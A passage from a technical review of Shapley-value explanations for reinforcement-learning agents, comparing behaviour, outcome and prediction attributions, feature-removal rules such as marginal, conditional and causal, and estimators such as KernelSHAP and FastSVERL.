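In the global game, the agent acts on partial information everywhere, so it may reach states that the original policy never visits. There may then be no visited states that match the known features, which leaves $\pi_C$ undefined. This problem is easy to miss in such a small grid. The local game has a milder form of it, since one bad action in $s$ can take the agent to an unfamiliar state. The measured loss then includes how badly the original policy performs there.

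One could also hide features and measure something other than return. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy, such as how strongly a warehouse robot tends to speed up towards people. They propose adapting the outcome method to such measures, but have not implemented it. This would let an operator investigate which features a dangerous habit depends on, even if the reward function has no term for that habit.

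### Behaviour, outcome and prediction compared

The road-sign example shows how far the three kinds of attribution can differ. At the first junction, where the sign points right, turning left leads to the destination by a route of the same length. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, which ends the episode. The behaviour column gives the attributions for the turn that the car actually makes:

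| Junction and feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, direction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First, distance | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second, direction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| Second, distance | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, so both features have positive behaviour attributions. Their outcome attributions are zero because a left turn would earn the same return of 8. The prediction attributions are negative because the sign shows that the car is still far from its destination.

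At the second junction, a car that observes neither feature turns the wrong way half the time. Its return is 9 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, or 4 on average. Observing either feature raises the return to 9, so the two features share a difference of 5. This difference comes entirely from the reward for arriving, rather than from step penalties as in the gridworld.

The equal split between direction and distance follows from averaging over visited states. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random, regardless of the distance. For this car, direction receives all 5 points of outcome credit at the second junction and distance receives none.

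This second car better fits the paper's description of a vehicle that follows arrows and ignores distances. But on the visited route, the arrow's direction can always be inferred from the distance, so the averaging rule gives the distance credit. A positive behaviour or outcome attribution is therefore not evidence that the policy uses the feature.

Prediction and outcome attributions can also differ on whether a feature matters at all. In the small grid where moving north is always best, the vertical coordinate in the lower row has a prediction attribution of −0.5 but an outcome attribution of 0.

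Tic-Tac-Toe gives the opposite result. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so with optimal play every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of 0. In the position the paper examines, the opponent has two squares in a line and the agent must block at the bottom centre or lose. All nine squares have a prediction attribution of 0, because the value estimate is always 0 and no square changes it. The opponent's two squares have the largest outcome attributions, because the agent needs to see them to know where to block.

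With a reward of −1 for losing and 0 for a draw, the nine outcome attributions add up to the probability that an agent unable to see the board would fail to block. In this game, even a perfectly accurate critic's prediction attributions would not show that the agent was one move from losing.

Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that constant policies and constant value functions are unusual, so they compared the two kinds of attribution in a randomly generated gridworld with 80 states. They found persistent differences there too.

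In the two-letter version of Mastermind, the relationship changes during a single game. In the opening state, the empty row where the guess will go has large positive behaviour attributions because it leads the agent to make its standard opening guess. Its prediction attributions are large and negative because an observer can infer from it that penalties for wrong guesses may still lie ahead. It has no outcome attribution because all four possible first guesses lead to the same expected return.

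After the first guess, the clue that narrows the code to two possibilities has positive behaviour and outcome attributions but a negative prediction attribution. By the last guess, the clues identify the code. They then have high attributions of all three kinds because they determine the right guess, secure the return that follows from it and show that the state is one of the best the agent can be in.

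The largest exact calculation in the paper is for Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines, which has about 175,000 states and 16 features, one for each square. The paper examines two successive states under a policy trained by Q-learning. In both, the square in column 4, row 2 had the largest behaviour and outcome attributions. The agent opens this square in the first state, and the number underneath is the only clue that identifies the second mine's location.

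The prediction attributions had a much more general pattern, positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones. A board with many unopened squares usually leaves more doubt about where the mines are, so the expected return is lower. These attributions are a reasonable explanation of the estimate, but they would not show a user which clue mattered most.

In the second state, the two squares with mines under them had negative outcome attributions. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour attributions supported this. With 16 features, each state has 65,536 coalitions, and each coalition needs its own estimate of the return. Estimating them one by one would mean solving a separate learning problem for every pair of a state and a coalition. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* instead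 trains a single value function that covers all the pairs.

### How the theory came to accept prediction attributions

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues criticised how earlier teams had used SHAP, arguing that Shapley values of a value function "do not meaningfully relate to performance or behaviour". They proposed the outcome game, then called SVERL-Performance, as the way to explain how well an agent does. Their main evidence was the grid where north is always best and the Tic-Tac-Toe position.

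The 2025 paper uses the same formula for the value function but presents the result as a valid explanation of predictions, alongside explanations of behaviour and outcomes. It adds a proof that averaging gives the closest estimate to the critic's output.

This reversal is smaller than it may seem, because the 2023 paper had already said that such Shapley values explain the value function as a predictor, though it treated that as a shortcoming. By 2025 the authors regarded an estimate of return as worth explaining in its own right, whether the agent or an outside observer makes it. They still object to reading a prediction attribution as an account of what the agent does or the return it obtains.

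The newer position is better. The claim that prediction attributions have no relation to behaviour was too strong, since in the dice game their signs match the agent's re-rolls exactly. Prediction attributions also divide up the critic's output, so an engineer can use them to find out why the critic gives a state a low value, which outcome attributions can't explain. To find out whether the agent could manage without its speed sensor, the engineer needs the global outcome game instead.

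### Methods that explain only the choice of action

Several other methods use Shapley values to explain an agent's choice of action, without asking what return the agent would obtain if it lacked a feature. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, introduce Counterfactual Shapley Values, which divide the gap in value between the best action and an alternative. In one version, the game for a coalition $C$ is

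$$g_s(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $Q^C$ is a value function trained on the features in $C$ alone. Another version compares the values of the states that the two actions lead to, and there are also versions that average over all the alternatives.

One test used a gridworld in which moving right is always best. In one corner, the state reached by moving right is worth 2 more than the state reached by the next-best action. The method attributes all of this difference to the second coordinate, the one that moving right changes. In another corner, the difference is also 2, but the two coordinates receive −1.2 and +3.2 because the next-best action leads to a different square.

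Shi and colleagues argue that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another, and that every Shapley-based method in reinforcement learning has this limitation. Their comparison of two actions is useful, but the general claim is wrong, because subtracting one action's Shapley values from another's gives the attributions for the difference in their values. Training a new value function for each coalition also brings back the problem Beechey and colleagues raised, that the retrained values may belong to an agent that behaves quite differently from the one under study.

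SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses behaviour attributions to build a simpler copy of a policy. It groups states by their Shapley values, finds points on the boundaries between the groups and fits a linear regression to them. The original method handles only two actions and a few well-defined features. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to Atari games by compressing the screen into 16 features and labelling each boundary point with the action the trained policy would take there. The extended method produces 36 boundary points for the nine actions of MsPacman.

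A follow-up paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points and fits decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to all the states and actions recorded over 1,000 episodes. Decision trees generally worked best, and linear regression was weakest in most settings. The method no longer uses Shapley values to select training data for the copy, only to show readers which features the policy responds to.

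Both papers give two formulas for the game, one that averages action probabilities and one, for deterministic policies, that averages the actions themselves. Only the first makes sense for Atari games. As Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023, an average of discrete actions has no meaning, since the average of actions 2 and 8 is action 5, which may be an unrelated move.

One agent in the ReShap experiments took the same action throughout its recorded MsPacman games, and Qian and colleagues report that its attributions were negligible. The local outcome game would also give every feature an attribution of zero, because hiding features can't change what such an agent does. The features could still have large prediction attributions, since some of the states the agent passes through would be worth more than others.

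## Choosing what stands in for the missing features

So far, both the prediction game and the outcome game have filled in missing features by averaging over visited states that match the known ones, which is called conditional removal. Researchers also use several other removal rules.

A small example makes the differences easy to see. An agent's state has two features: whether it holds a key and whether a lamp is on. The critic returns 10 if the agent holds the key and 0 if it doesn't, and ignores the lamp. In the visited states, the lamp is on exactly when the agent holds the key, and half of the visits are to the state with both. That is the state to explain, and its value is 10. (It makes no difference here which reward source the 10 comes from.)

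The table shows the critic's output for each coalition under each rule, followed by the attributions:

| Rule | Neither known | Key only | Lamp only | Both | Key receives | Lamp receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with neither | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal, key lights lamp | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
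| Causal, lamp gives key | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Asymmetric, lamp first | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Once the key is known, the output is 10 under every rule. The rules differ mostly in what the critic should return when only the lamp is known.

### A fixed baseline

The simplest rule picks one reference state $b$ and gives every missing feature the value it has there:

$$g_s(C) = V(s_C, b_{\bar C})$$

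Here $\bar C$ stands for the features outside the coalition. If $b$ is the state with neither key nor lamp, adding the key raises the output from 0 to 10 whether it is added before or after the lamp, and adding the lamp never changes the output. The attributions add up to $V(s) - V(b)$, so they explain the difference in value between $s$ and another particular state instead of an average. An engineer could use this to compare a lander's present state with its state five seconds earlier.

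*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the baseline can also reflect what the user can change. Its example is a rejected loan applicant, who could finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age receives no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can act on. Similarly, for an agent that controls its speed but not the wind, the baseline could use the current wind.

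They also prove a uniqueness theorem whose axioms concern the model itself rather than the game, as Shapley's do. One axiom requires that a feature the model ignores receives zero. Another requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Under some technical conditions, only the baseline rule satisfies these two axioms together with linearity, symmetry and indifference to units of measurement.

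The theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use. If the baseline in the example were the state with both key and lamp, both attributions would be zero. The rule also mixes feature values from two states, so it evaluates the critic with the lamp on and no key, a combination that never occurs.

### Marginal removal

Marginal removal draws the missing features from the visited states without regard to the known ones:

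$$g_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

If only the lamp is known, half of the draws include the key, so the output averages 5. Using each visited state as the baseline in turn and averaging the results gives the same attributions. Half of the baselines have neither feature and give 10 for the key and 0 for the lamp. The other half are identical to the state being explained and give 0 for both. The averages are 5 for the key and 0 for the lamp.

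Marginal removal is easy to compute because it needs no model of how the features relate to each other, and it always gives zero to a feature that the critic ignores. Standard software is also likely to use it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average, but KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, approximates this with a marginal average. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, also use marginal removal by default.

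One variant draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the missing features. This can even change the total to be divided. Suppose a different critic returned 10 only when the agent had the key and the lamp was on. With neither feature known, ordinary marginal removal would give 5, but separate draws would give 2.5 because they produce both features together only a quarter of the time. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they saw, even though it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal removal. Their rating suggests that people find the variant easy to read, but it is little evidence that the attributions are right.

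### Conditional removal

Conditional removal uses $g_s(C) = \mathbb{E}[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$. Every visited state with the lamp on also has the key, so conditioning on the lamp alone gives 10. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole increase of 5, so each averages 2.5.

The rule gives the closest guess to the critic's output and evaluates the critic only on states that the agent visits. If the critic is exact, the average is the expected return given the known features, so the attributions depend on the environment and the policy, not on how the network computes its output.

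However, the rule needs enough matching states, and exact matches are rare when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case in which each of a state's feature values appears nowhere else in the data. Any single feature then identifies the state, so the first one added receives the whole difference between the state's value and the average, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. For a lander state with eight such readings and a value of 20, where the average value is 60, each reading would receive −5 regardless of what the critic had learned.

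An analyst can count near matches instead. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on a medical dataset and found that the attributions changed with the tolerance. They saw no clear way to choose one.

### Causal removal

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, treat adding a feature to a coalition as setting its value, where conditional removal treats it as observing the value:

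$$g_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr]$$

The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone forces the features in $C$ to take these values, and the other features then respond as they would in the real world.

If picking up the key lights the lamp, turning the lamp on by hand doesn't give the agent a key. The agent still has one only half of the time, so the critic's output averages 5. The key receives 5 and the lamp 0, as under marginal removal. If instead the lamp gives the agent the key, perhaps because its light opens a box, turning on the lamp guarantees the key. The average is then 10, and each feature receives 2.5.

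A third possibility is that one button lights the lamp and releases the key. Turning on the lamp alone would again leave the key unchanged, so the attributions would be 5 and 0. All three worlds can produce the same visited states, so the analyst can't tell which attributions are right from the frequencies of those states, and has to know something about how the world works.

An attribution based on causal removal can also be split into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the model's output when the feature's value is put in but the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change that occurs because setting the feature alters that distribution. When the lamp gives the key, the lamp's 2.5 is entirely indirect and the key's 2.5 is entirely direct. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects.

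If the analyst knows what causes each feature, and no hidden cause affects several of them, the distribution needed is

$$P\bigl(S_{\bar C} \mid do(S_C = s_C)\bigr) = \prod_{j \in \bar C} P\bigl(S_j \mid \text{causes of } S_j\bigr),$$

with any causes in $C$ fixed at their known values. Heskes and colleagues admit that people rarely have a complete causal model. Their practical version needs only a rough ordering of groups of features. For each group, the analyst must also say whether its members are related because they influence each other or because they share a hidden cause.

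A model that predicts daily bike rentals shows how marginal and causal attributions can differ. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal attributions explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal attributions also gave credit to the season, since 13°C is cool for October in Washington but warm for December. The causal explanation is more informative, but the paper leaves the question of whether it serves people better to future user studies.

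### Asymmetric orderings

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional removal but change how the marginal contributions are averaged. Instead of weighting all orders equally, the analyst chooses a weight $w(o)$ for each order $o$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_o w(o)\,\bigl(g(B_i(o) \cup \{i\}) - g(B_i(o))\bigr)$$

Here $B_i(o)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and the weights add up to 1. The result still satisfies efficiency, linearity and nullity, but generally violates symmetry.

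Frye and colleagues argue that if one feature fully determines another, the user may want to credit only the cause, which the symmetry axiom doesn't allow. If the lamp determines the key, the analyst can choose to use only the order in which the lamp comes first. The lamp then receives 5 and the key 0, although the critic's output doesn't depend on the lamp. The reverse order favours the immediate cause and gives the key all 5.

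Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status and education. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features.

The method's weakness is that specifying an order can change the result even if the earlier feature has no effect on the later one. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4 whenever the output is 1. Putting one feature first changes its value to 0 and the other's to 1/2. Causal removal with equally weighted orders still gives each feature 1/4.

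### A network trained with inputs missing

Another option is to train the agent from the start with some of its inputs hidden. The network then produces an output for every coalition of features, so no removal rule has to be added afterwards. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained Connect Four agents this way in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*.

For the key and the lamp, a value network trained in this way to predict returns would ideally output 5 with neither feature and 10 with either or both. Its attributions would be 2.5 and 2.5, the same as under conditional removal. This assumes hiding the inputs during training doesn't change how the agent acts. If it does, the visited states and the returns may change too.

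Beechey and colleagues' objection to a "missing" symbol doesn't apply here, since the symbol appears in the network's inputs throughout training. However, the method can't explain an existing agent trained without hidden inputs, because a new network trained with them may behave differently.

### The objection to conditional removal

Researchers have long disputed attributions like the lamp's 2.5 under conditional removal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with the same structure but outputs of 0 and 1, so the ignored feature receives 0.25. They consider this plainly wrong because changing that feature never changes the output.

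Their argument is about causes within the computer program, not in the outside world. They distinguish a real feature, such as the lamp, from the number the model receives. An engineer can enter "lamp on" without touching the lamp, and doing so doesn't change the other inputs. To find out how an input affects the output, the engineer should therefore draw the other inputs from their usual distribution, which is marginal removal. On this view, the approximation used in SHAP is correct, and the conditional definition it was meant to approximate is mistaken.

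Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models. They took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which for a linear model is its marginal attribution by definition. Marginal attributions came much closer to this than conditional ones did. The experiments therefore show that the software estimates marginal attributions accurately, but they don't help to decide between the rules.

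Sundararajan and Najmi raise an objection similar to that of Janzing and colleagues. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and conditional removal gave credit to those seven anyway. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it ignores.

Even the sign of a conditional attribution can mislead. One example is a model that returns $100x + y$, with three equally common data points at $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ always raises the output, but the conditional attribution of $y$ is about −7.9 at $(1,1)$ and +16.1 at $(1,0)$, because $y = 0$ implies that $x = 1$.

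They also say that conditional removal can violate linearity. This would matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, because attributions for differences between Q-values depend on linearity. But their example doesn't show a violation, because it compares games with different players, leaving out of each game any feature that the function doesn't use. If both features take part in every game, the attributions add up as they should, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

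### The objection to marginal removal

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the "data manifold" is roughly the set of realistic inputs), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that marginal removal evaluates a model on inputs that could never occur. Training does not directly teach a neural network what to output for those inputs, so it may return almost anything.

Suppose the key-and-lamp critic were a neural network that returned 50 for a key with the lamp off. The agent never reaches this state, so the critic would be just as accurate as before. With only the key known, marginal removal would average 10 and 50 to get 30. The key's attribution would be +15 and the lamp's −10. Conditional attributions would still be 2.5 and 2.5, because they don't use the impossible state.

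Whether a network ignores the lamp may also be an accident of training. If a linear critic starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent, the weights for the key and the lamp receive identical updates because the two features always have the same value. The critic ends up adding 5 for the key and 5 for the lamp, and its marginal attributions are 2.5 and 2.5. Another critic might use only the lamp and have marginal attributions of 0 and 5. All of these critics give the same value to every state the agent visits.

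A model can be trained so that its marginal attributions hide what it depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing it for changing its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Averaged over the data, its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while its conditional attributions stayed similar to those of the original network.

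Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a strongly biased model can be deliberately made to look harmless when the explanation method relies on unrealistic inputs.

In another experiment with a known right answer, Frye and colleagues generated data points with 20 readings of a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the unusual points, the first five readings were of the opposite value. A detector learned to find these points with perfect accuracy, so a good explanation should give the five largest attributions to the first five readings. Marginal attributions failed to do this for about a quarter of the points at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional attributions failed much less often. Marginal removal combined readings from different points, which created unusual combinations even when the first five readings weren't among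 the known features.

### Replies and the present state of the dispute

Supporters of conditional removal can accept that it credits unused features, because they want to measure the information a feature carries about the output, and the lamp carries as much as the key. Frye and colleagues tested this interpretation on a model of drug use with ten binary features. They retrained the model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the resulting accuracies. These values closely matched the original model's conditional attributions, so the attributions showed which features were useful for prediction.

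Supporters of marginal removal can also defend its result in the census experiment, because the new network barely responds to the input for sex and an attribution of zero describes that correctly. The zero doesn't show whether predictions still differ between men and women, since other features can carry the same information, and it would mislead someone who read it that way. But conditional attributions would mislead someone checking whether the developers had removed the network's direct dependence on sex.

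The outlier experiment is harder to answer in this way. An engineer who wants to know how a critic uses its inputs will rarely care how it responds to a combination of feature values that can't exist. If such responses dominate the result, marginal attributions are a poor guide even to how the critic uses its inputs, which is what they are meant to show.

Recent papers disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as the standard, although widely used software defaults to marginal removal. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours conditional removal, arguing that the baseline and marginal rules put too much weight on a model's algebraic form. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for conditional attributions that also offers causal and asymmetric values. The paper makes the objection about implausible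 inputs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more usefully argues that the two rules answer different questions. Marginal removal is for debugging a model and finding out how it works, while conditional removal is for measuring how useful a feature is for prediction. The two agree in general only when the features are independent. Their different purposes explain most of the dispute, including the lamp, whose attribution should be 0 for debugging and 2.5 for measuring usefulness for prediction.

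Both rules for replacing missing features still have practical weaknesses. Marginal attributions can depend on meaningless outputs, and conditional attributions can depend on how the analyst estimates the averages. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages for conditional attributions, one of them shapr, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the importances they report.

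### What changes when the data come from a policy

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy produces the visited states, whereas in ordinary prediction the dataset usually exists before training. A new policy can therefore change the attributions even if the critic stays the same.

This is partly because the average value changes. Suppose the agent learns to find the key sooner and has it in 90% of visited states, with the lamp still on whenever it has the key. The average rises from 5 to 9. The key's marginal attribution falls from 5 to 1, and the conditional attributions of the key and the lamp each fall from 2.5 to 0.5. With a fixed baseline, the key's attribution would stay at 10 and the lamp's at 0.

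A new policy can also change how the features are related. For example, the lamp and key might go together only because the agent turns on the lamp when it picks up the key. If the agent starts switching the lamp at random instead, all four combinations may become equally common. The critic and its average of 5 would be unchanged, but the lamp would no longer carry information about the key. The key's conditional attribution would rise from 2.5 to 5, and the lamp's would fall from 2.5 to 0.

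The same habit complicates causal removal. The key lights the lamp only through the agent's action, so an analyst needs to know about the policy as well as the environment. An arrow in the causal diagram may become wrong when the policy changes.

It also matters why a state is missing from the data. It may be impossible, like a lander touching the ground while 50 metres above it, or it may be one that a good policy avoids, like a lander flying upside down. Marginal removal may produce inputs of both kinds. The critic's value for an upside-down lander could be useful to an engineer who worries about gusts of wind, and the critic may have learned it from poor flights early in training. Conditional removal based on the finished policy would leave that state out.

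Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional removal but say that their framework also works with other rules. The choice of rule affects behaviour and outcome attributions too. In the road-sign example, conditional removal divided the credit equally between direction and distance. Marginal removal can combine an arrow from one sign with a distance from the other, so if the car's policy follows the arrow and ignores the distance, direction gets all 5 points of outcome credit at the second junction.

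### Causal and marginal values for a robot arm

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares two of the removal rules on a physical robot. The robot's arm had to move a lever to a target angle, and the agent received a reward of −1 at each step until the lever was within 0.025 radians of the target. The agent was trained in simulation and had both an actor and a critic. The study explains the actor's choices, so it is evidence about the removal rules but not about attributions of value.

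The state had eight features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's angle and its target angle. The actor's four outputs moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. Remman and colleagues recorded 15 episodes on the real robot and chose three moments to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They used the episodes without those moments as reference data.

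The causal version put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. It generally attributed more to the joint angles and less to the distances than the marginal version, computed with KernelSHAP, did. While the arm was pulling, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the marginal attributions for three of the four outputs.

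Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can produce explanations closer to human intuition. They argue that the joint angles should matter because the actor controls them. But the evidence is their own reading of three moments, with no known right answer to compare against. The joint angles also get extra credit largely because they were placed before the distances, so that credit isn't independent evidence that the order was right.

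In one contrary result, the lever's angle had the lowest causal attributions overall at the moment of grasping, even though the robot presumably needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. Its marginal attributions were much higher. Remman and colleagues call this curious and suspect that the causal method assigned some of the lever's credit to features earlier in the order.

The software also required them to include causal links that they didn't believe in. The target angle is independent of everything else but still needed a place in the order. This seems to have done little harm, because the target angle received similar values under both methods. The order also implied that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which they said isn't necessarily true.

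Another difficulty is that a single order had to be used for the whole task. The joint angles always determine the gripper's position geometrically, but they affect the lever's angle only when the arm is moving the lever. Before contact, the link in the data between the joint angles and the lever's angle may come mostly from how the policy approaches the lever.

### Which rule fits which question

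The right rule depends on what the user wants to know about the critic:

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Why does this state have a higher value than that one? | Baseline, with the other state as the reference |
| Which inputs does the network's output depend on? | Marginal |
| Which features help an observer predict the critic's output? | Conditional |
| How would the critic's output change if someone changed a feature in the world? | Causal |
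| How much of the output can be credited to the first cause in a known chain? | Asymmetric, with causes first |

Training with inputs missing makes sense for an agent that will have to work with failed sensors, because the agent will then be using the network's outputs for partial inputs.

When marginal attributions matter, an analyst should check whether a few of the combined inputs are possible and whether the critic's outputs for them are reasonable. A causal or asymmetric attribution is only as good as the assumed order, so the calculation is worth repeating with any other order that seems plausible.

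If the question isn't clear in advance, it helps to compute both marginal and conditional attributions. A feature with a marginal attribution of zero and a large conditional one, like the lamp, probably gets its credit from its relationship with other features. If the critic's outputs on unvisited states are reasonable, this pattern suggests that the feature helps predict the value but that the network makes little direct use of it.

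## Computing attributions for larger agents

An exact calculation requires the value of every coalition, and a game with $n$ features has $2^n$ coalitions. Under conditional removal, finding each value can require searching every state for matches. The computation needed to explain one state therefore grows in proportion to $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Twenty features give about a million coalitions, and 30 give about 1.07 billion. Rachum and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

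For larger agents, an analyst has to estimate the attributions. One way is to sample some of the coalitions, and another is to train neural networks that estimate the attributions for all states at once.

### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Add the features one at a time in that order, computing the coalition's value after each addition.
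3. Credit each feature with the change that occurred when it joined.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

The estimate's error depends on how much a feature's marginal contribution varies from order to order. If this contribution has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error after $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. When $\sigma = 2$, using 400 orders gives a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate will usually be within 0.2 of the true value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

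With 30 features, each order passes through 29 coalitions between the empty one and the full one, so the 400 orders need about 11,600 coalition values instead of 1.07 billion. The changes within each order always add up to the right total, so a correct total is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

This budget assumes that each coalition's value is exact. Beechey and colleagues outline a version for prediction attributions that takes less computation. For each sample, it draws one visited state that matches the features already added and another that also matches the new feature, then takes the difference between the critic's two outputs. Suppose the critic's outputs have a standard deviation of 6 among matching states. One sample then has a variance of $2^2 + 6^2 + 6^2 = 76$ instead of 4, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 7,600 samples.

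### Fitting a regression

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Give each feature a number $\phi_i$, and predict a coalition's value by adding its members' numbers to $g(\emptyset)$. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimize

$$\sum_{C} w(C)\Bigl(g(C) - g(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},$$

subject to the efficiency condition $\sum_i \phi_i = g(F) - g(\emptyset)$. The first sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones.

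In the key-and-lamp example under conditional removal, the value is 5 with neither feature known and 10 with either or both. Each feature alone adds 5, so the regression minimizes $(\phi_{\text{key}} - 5)^2 + (\phi_{\text{lamp}} - 5)^2$. The two attributions must add up to 5, so the best choice is 2.5 each, as before.

KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to these weights and solves the regression on that sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that KernelSHAP's bias was negligible and that its variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples. They also built a provably unbiased version, but on census data it needed about 30 times as many samples to reach the same error.

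Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If the attributions run from −12 to +8, sampling would stop once the largest standard error fell below 0.2. This rule accounts only for sampling error. If the coalition values are wrong, the estimates will converge on the wrong attributions as more samples are added.

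They also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any game is the sum of an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an odd part, which gives them opposite values. In the even part, a feature's contribution to any coalition cancels its contribution to the coalition of all the remaining features, because the two are opposite and equally weighted. The even part therefore adds nothing to any Shapley value, and pairing stops it from adding noise to the estimates.

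### Newer estimators

Fumagalli and colleagues use this result in OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part of the game and can include interactions between features. They compared 11 estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 features, allowing each estimator roughly 100 coalition values per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank. On the 30-feature game, its mean squared error was about 26 times smaller than the error from sampling feature orders.

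RegressionMSR came second, but it beat OddSHAP on two of the smaller games. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the method fits a learned function to the game and reuses its samples, so the variance of its estimates depends on how well that function fits. None of the eight games came from a reinforcement learning agent, so the ranking might differ for a critic.

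Other new methods choose which coalition to evaluate next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for each unevaluated coalition, and uses the model to derive a range for each Shapley value. *ShapleyOG* (2026) keeps the accuracy of this approach but cuts its overhead by orders of magnitude. Choosing coalitions typically takes less time than evaluating them if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second. A critic usually runs much faster than that, but simulating whole episodes for an outcome attribution may well be slower. Simpler estimators still did better on a few small games.

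### FastSVERL

Sampling has to be repeated for every new state, and for all states whenever the agent changes. FastSVERL avoids this by training networks that cover all states. Beechey and Şimşek presented it in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025). It adapts *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), a method for ordinary prediction models.

For prediction attributions, FastSVERL uses two networks. The first, the characteristic model, estimates the value of any coalition in any state. Each training step draws a visited state $s$ and a random coalition, replaces the features outside the coalition with a marker, and moves the network's output towards $V(s)$. The ideal output is the coalition's value under conditional removal. In theory, the marker can be any number the features never take, but very large markers made training less stable.

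The second network, the Shapley model, takes a complete state and outputs one number per feature. The regression above trains it by drawing a random state $s$ and coalition $C$, then moving the sum of its outputs for the features in $C$ towards $g_s(C) - g_s(\emptyset)$.

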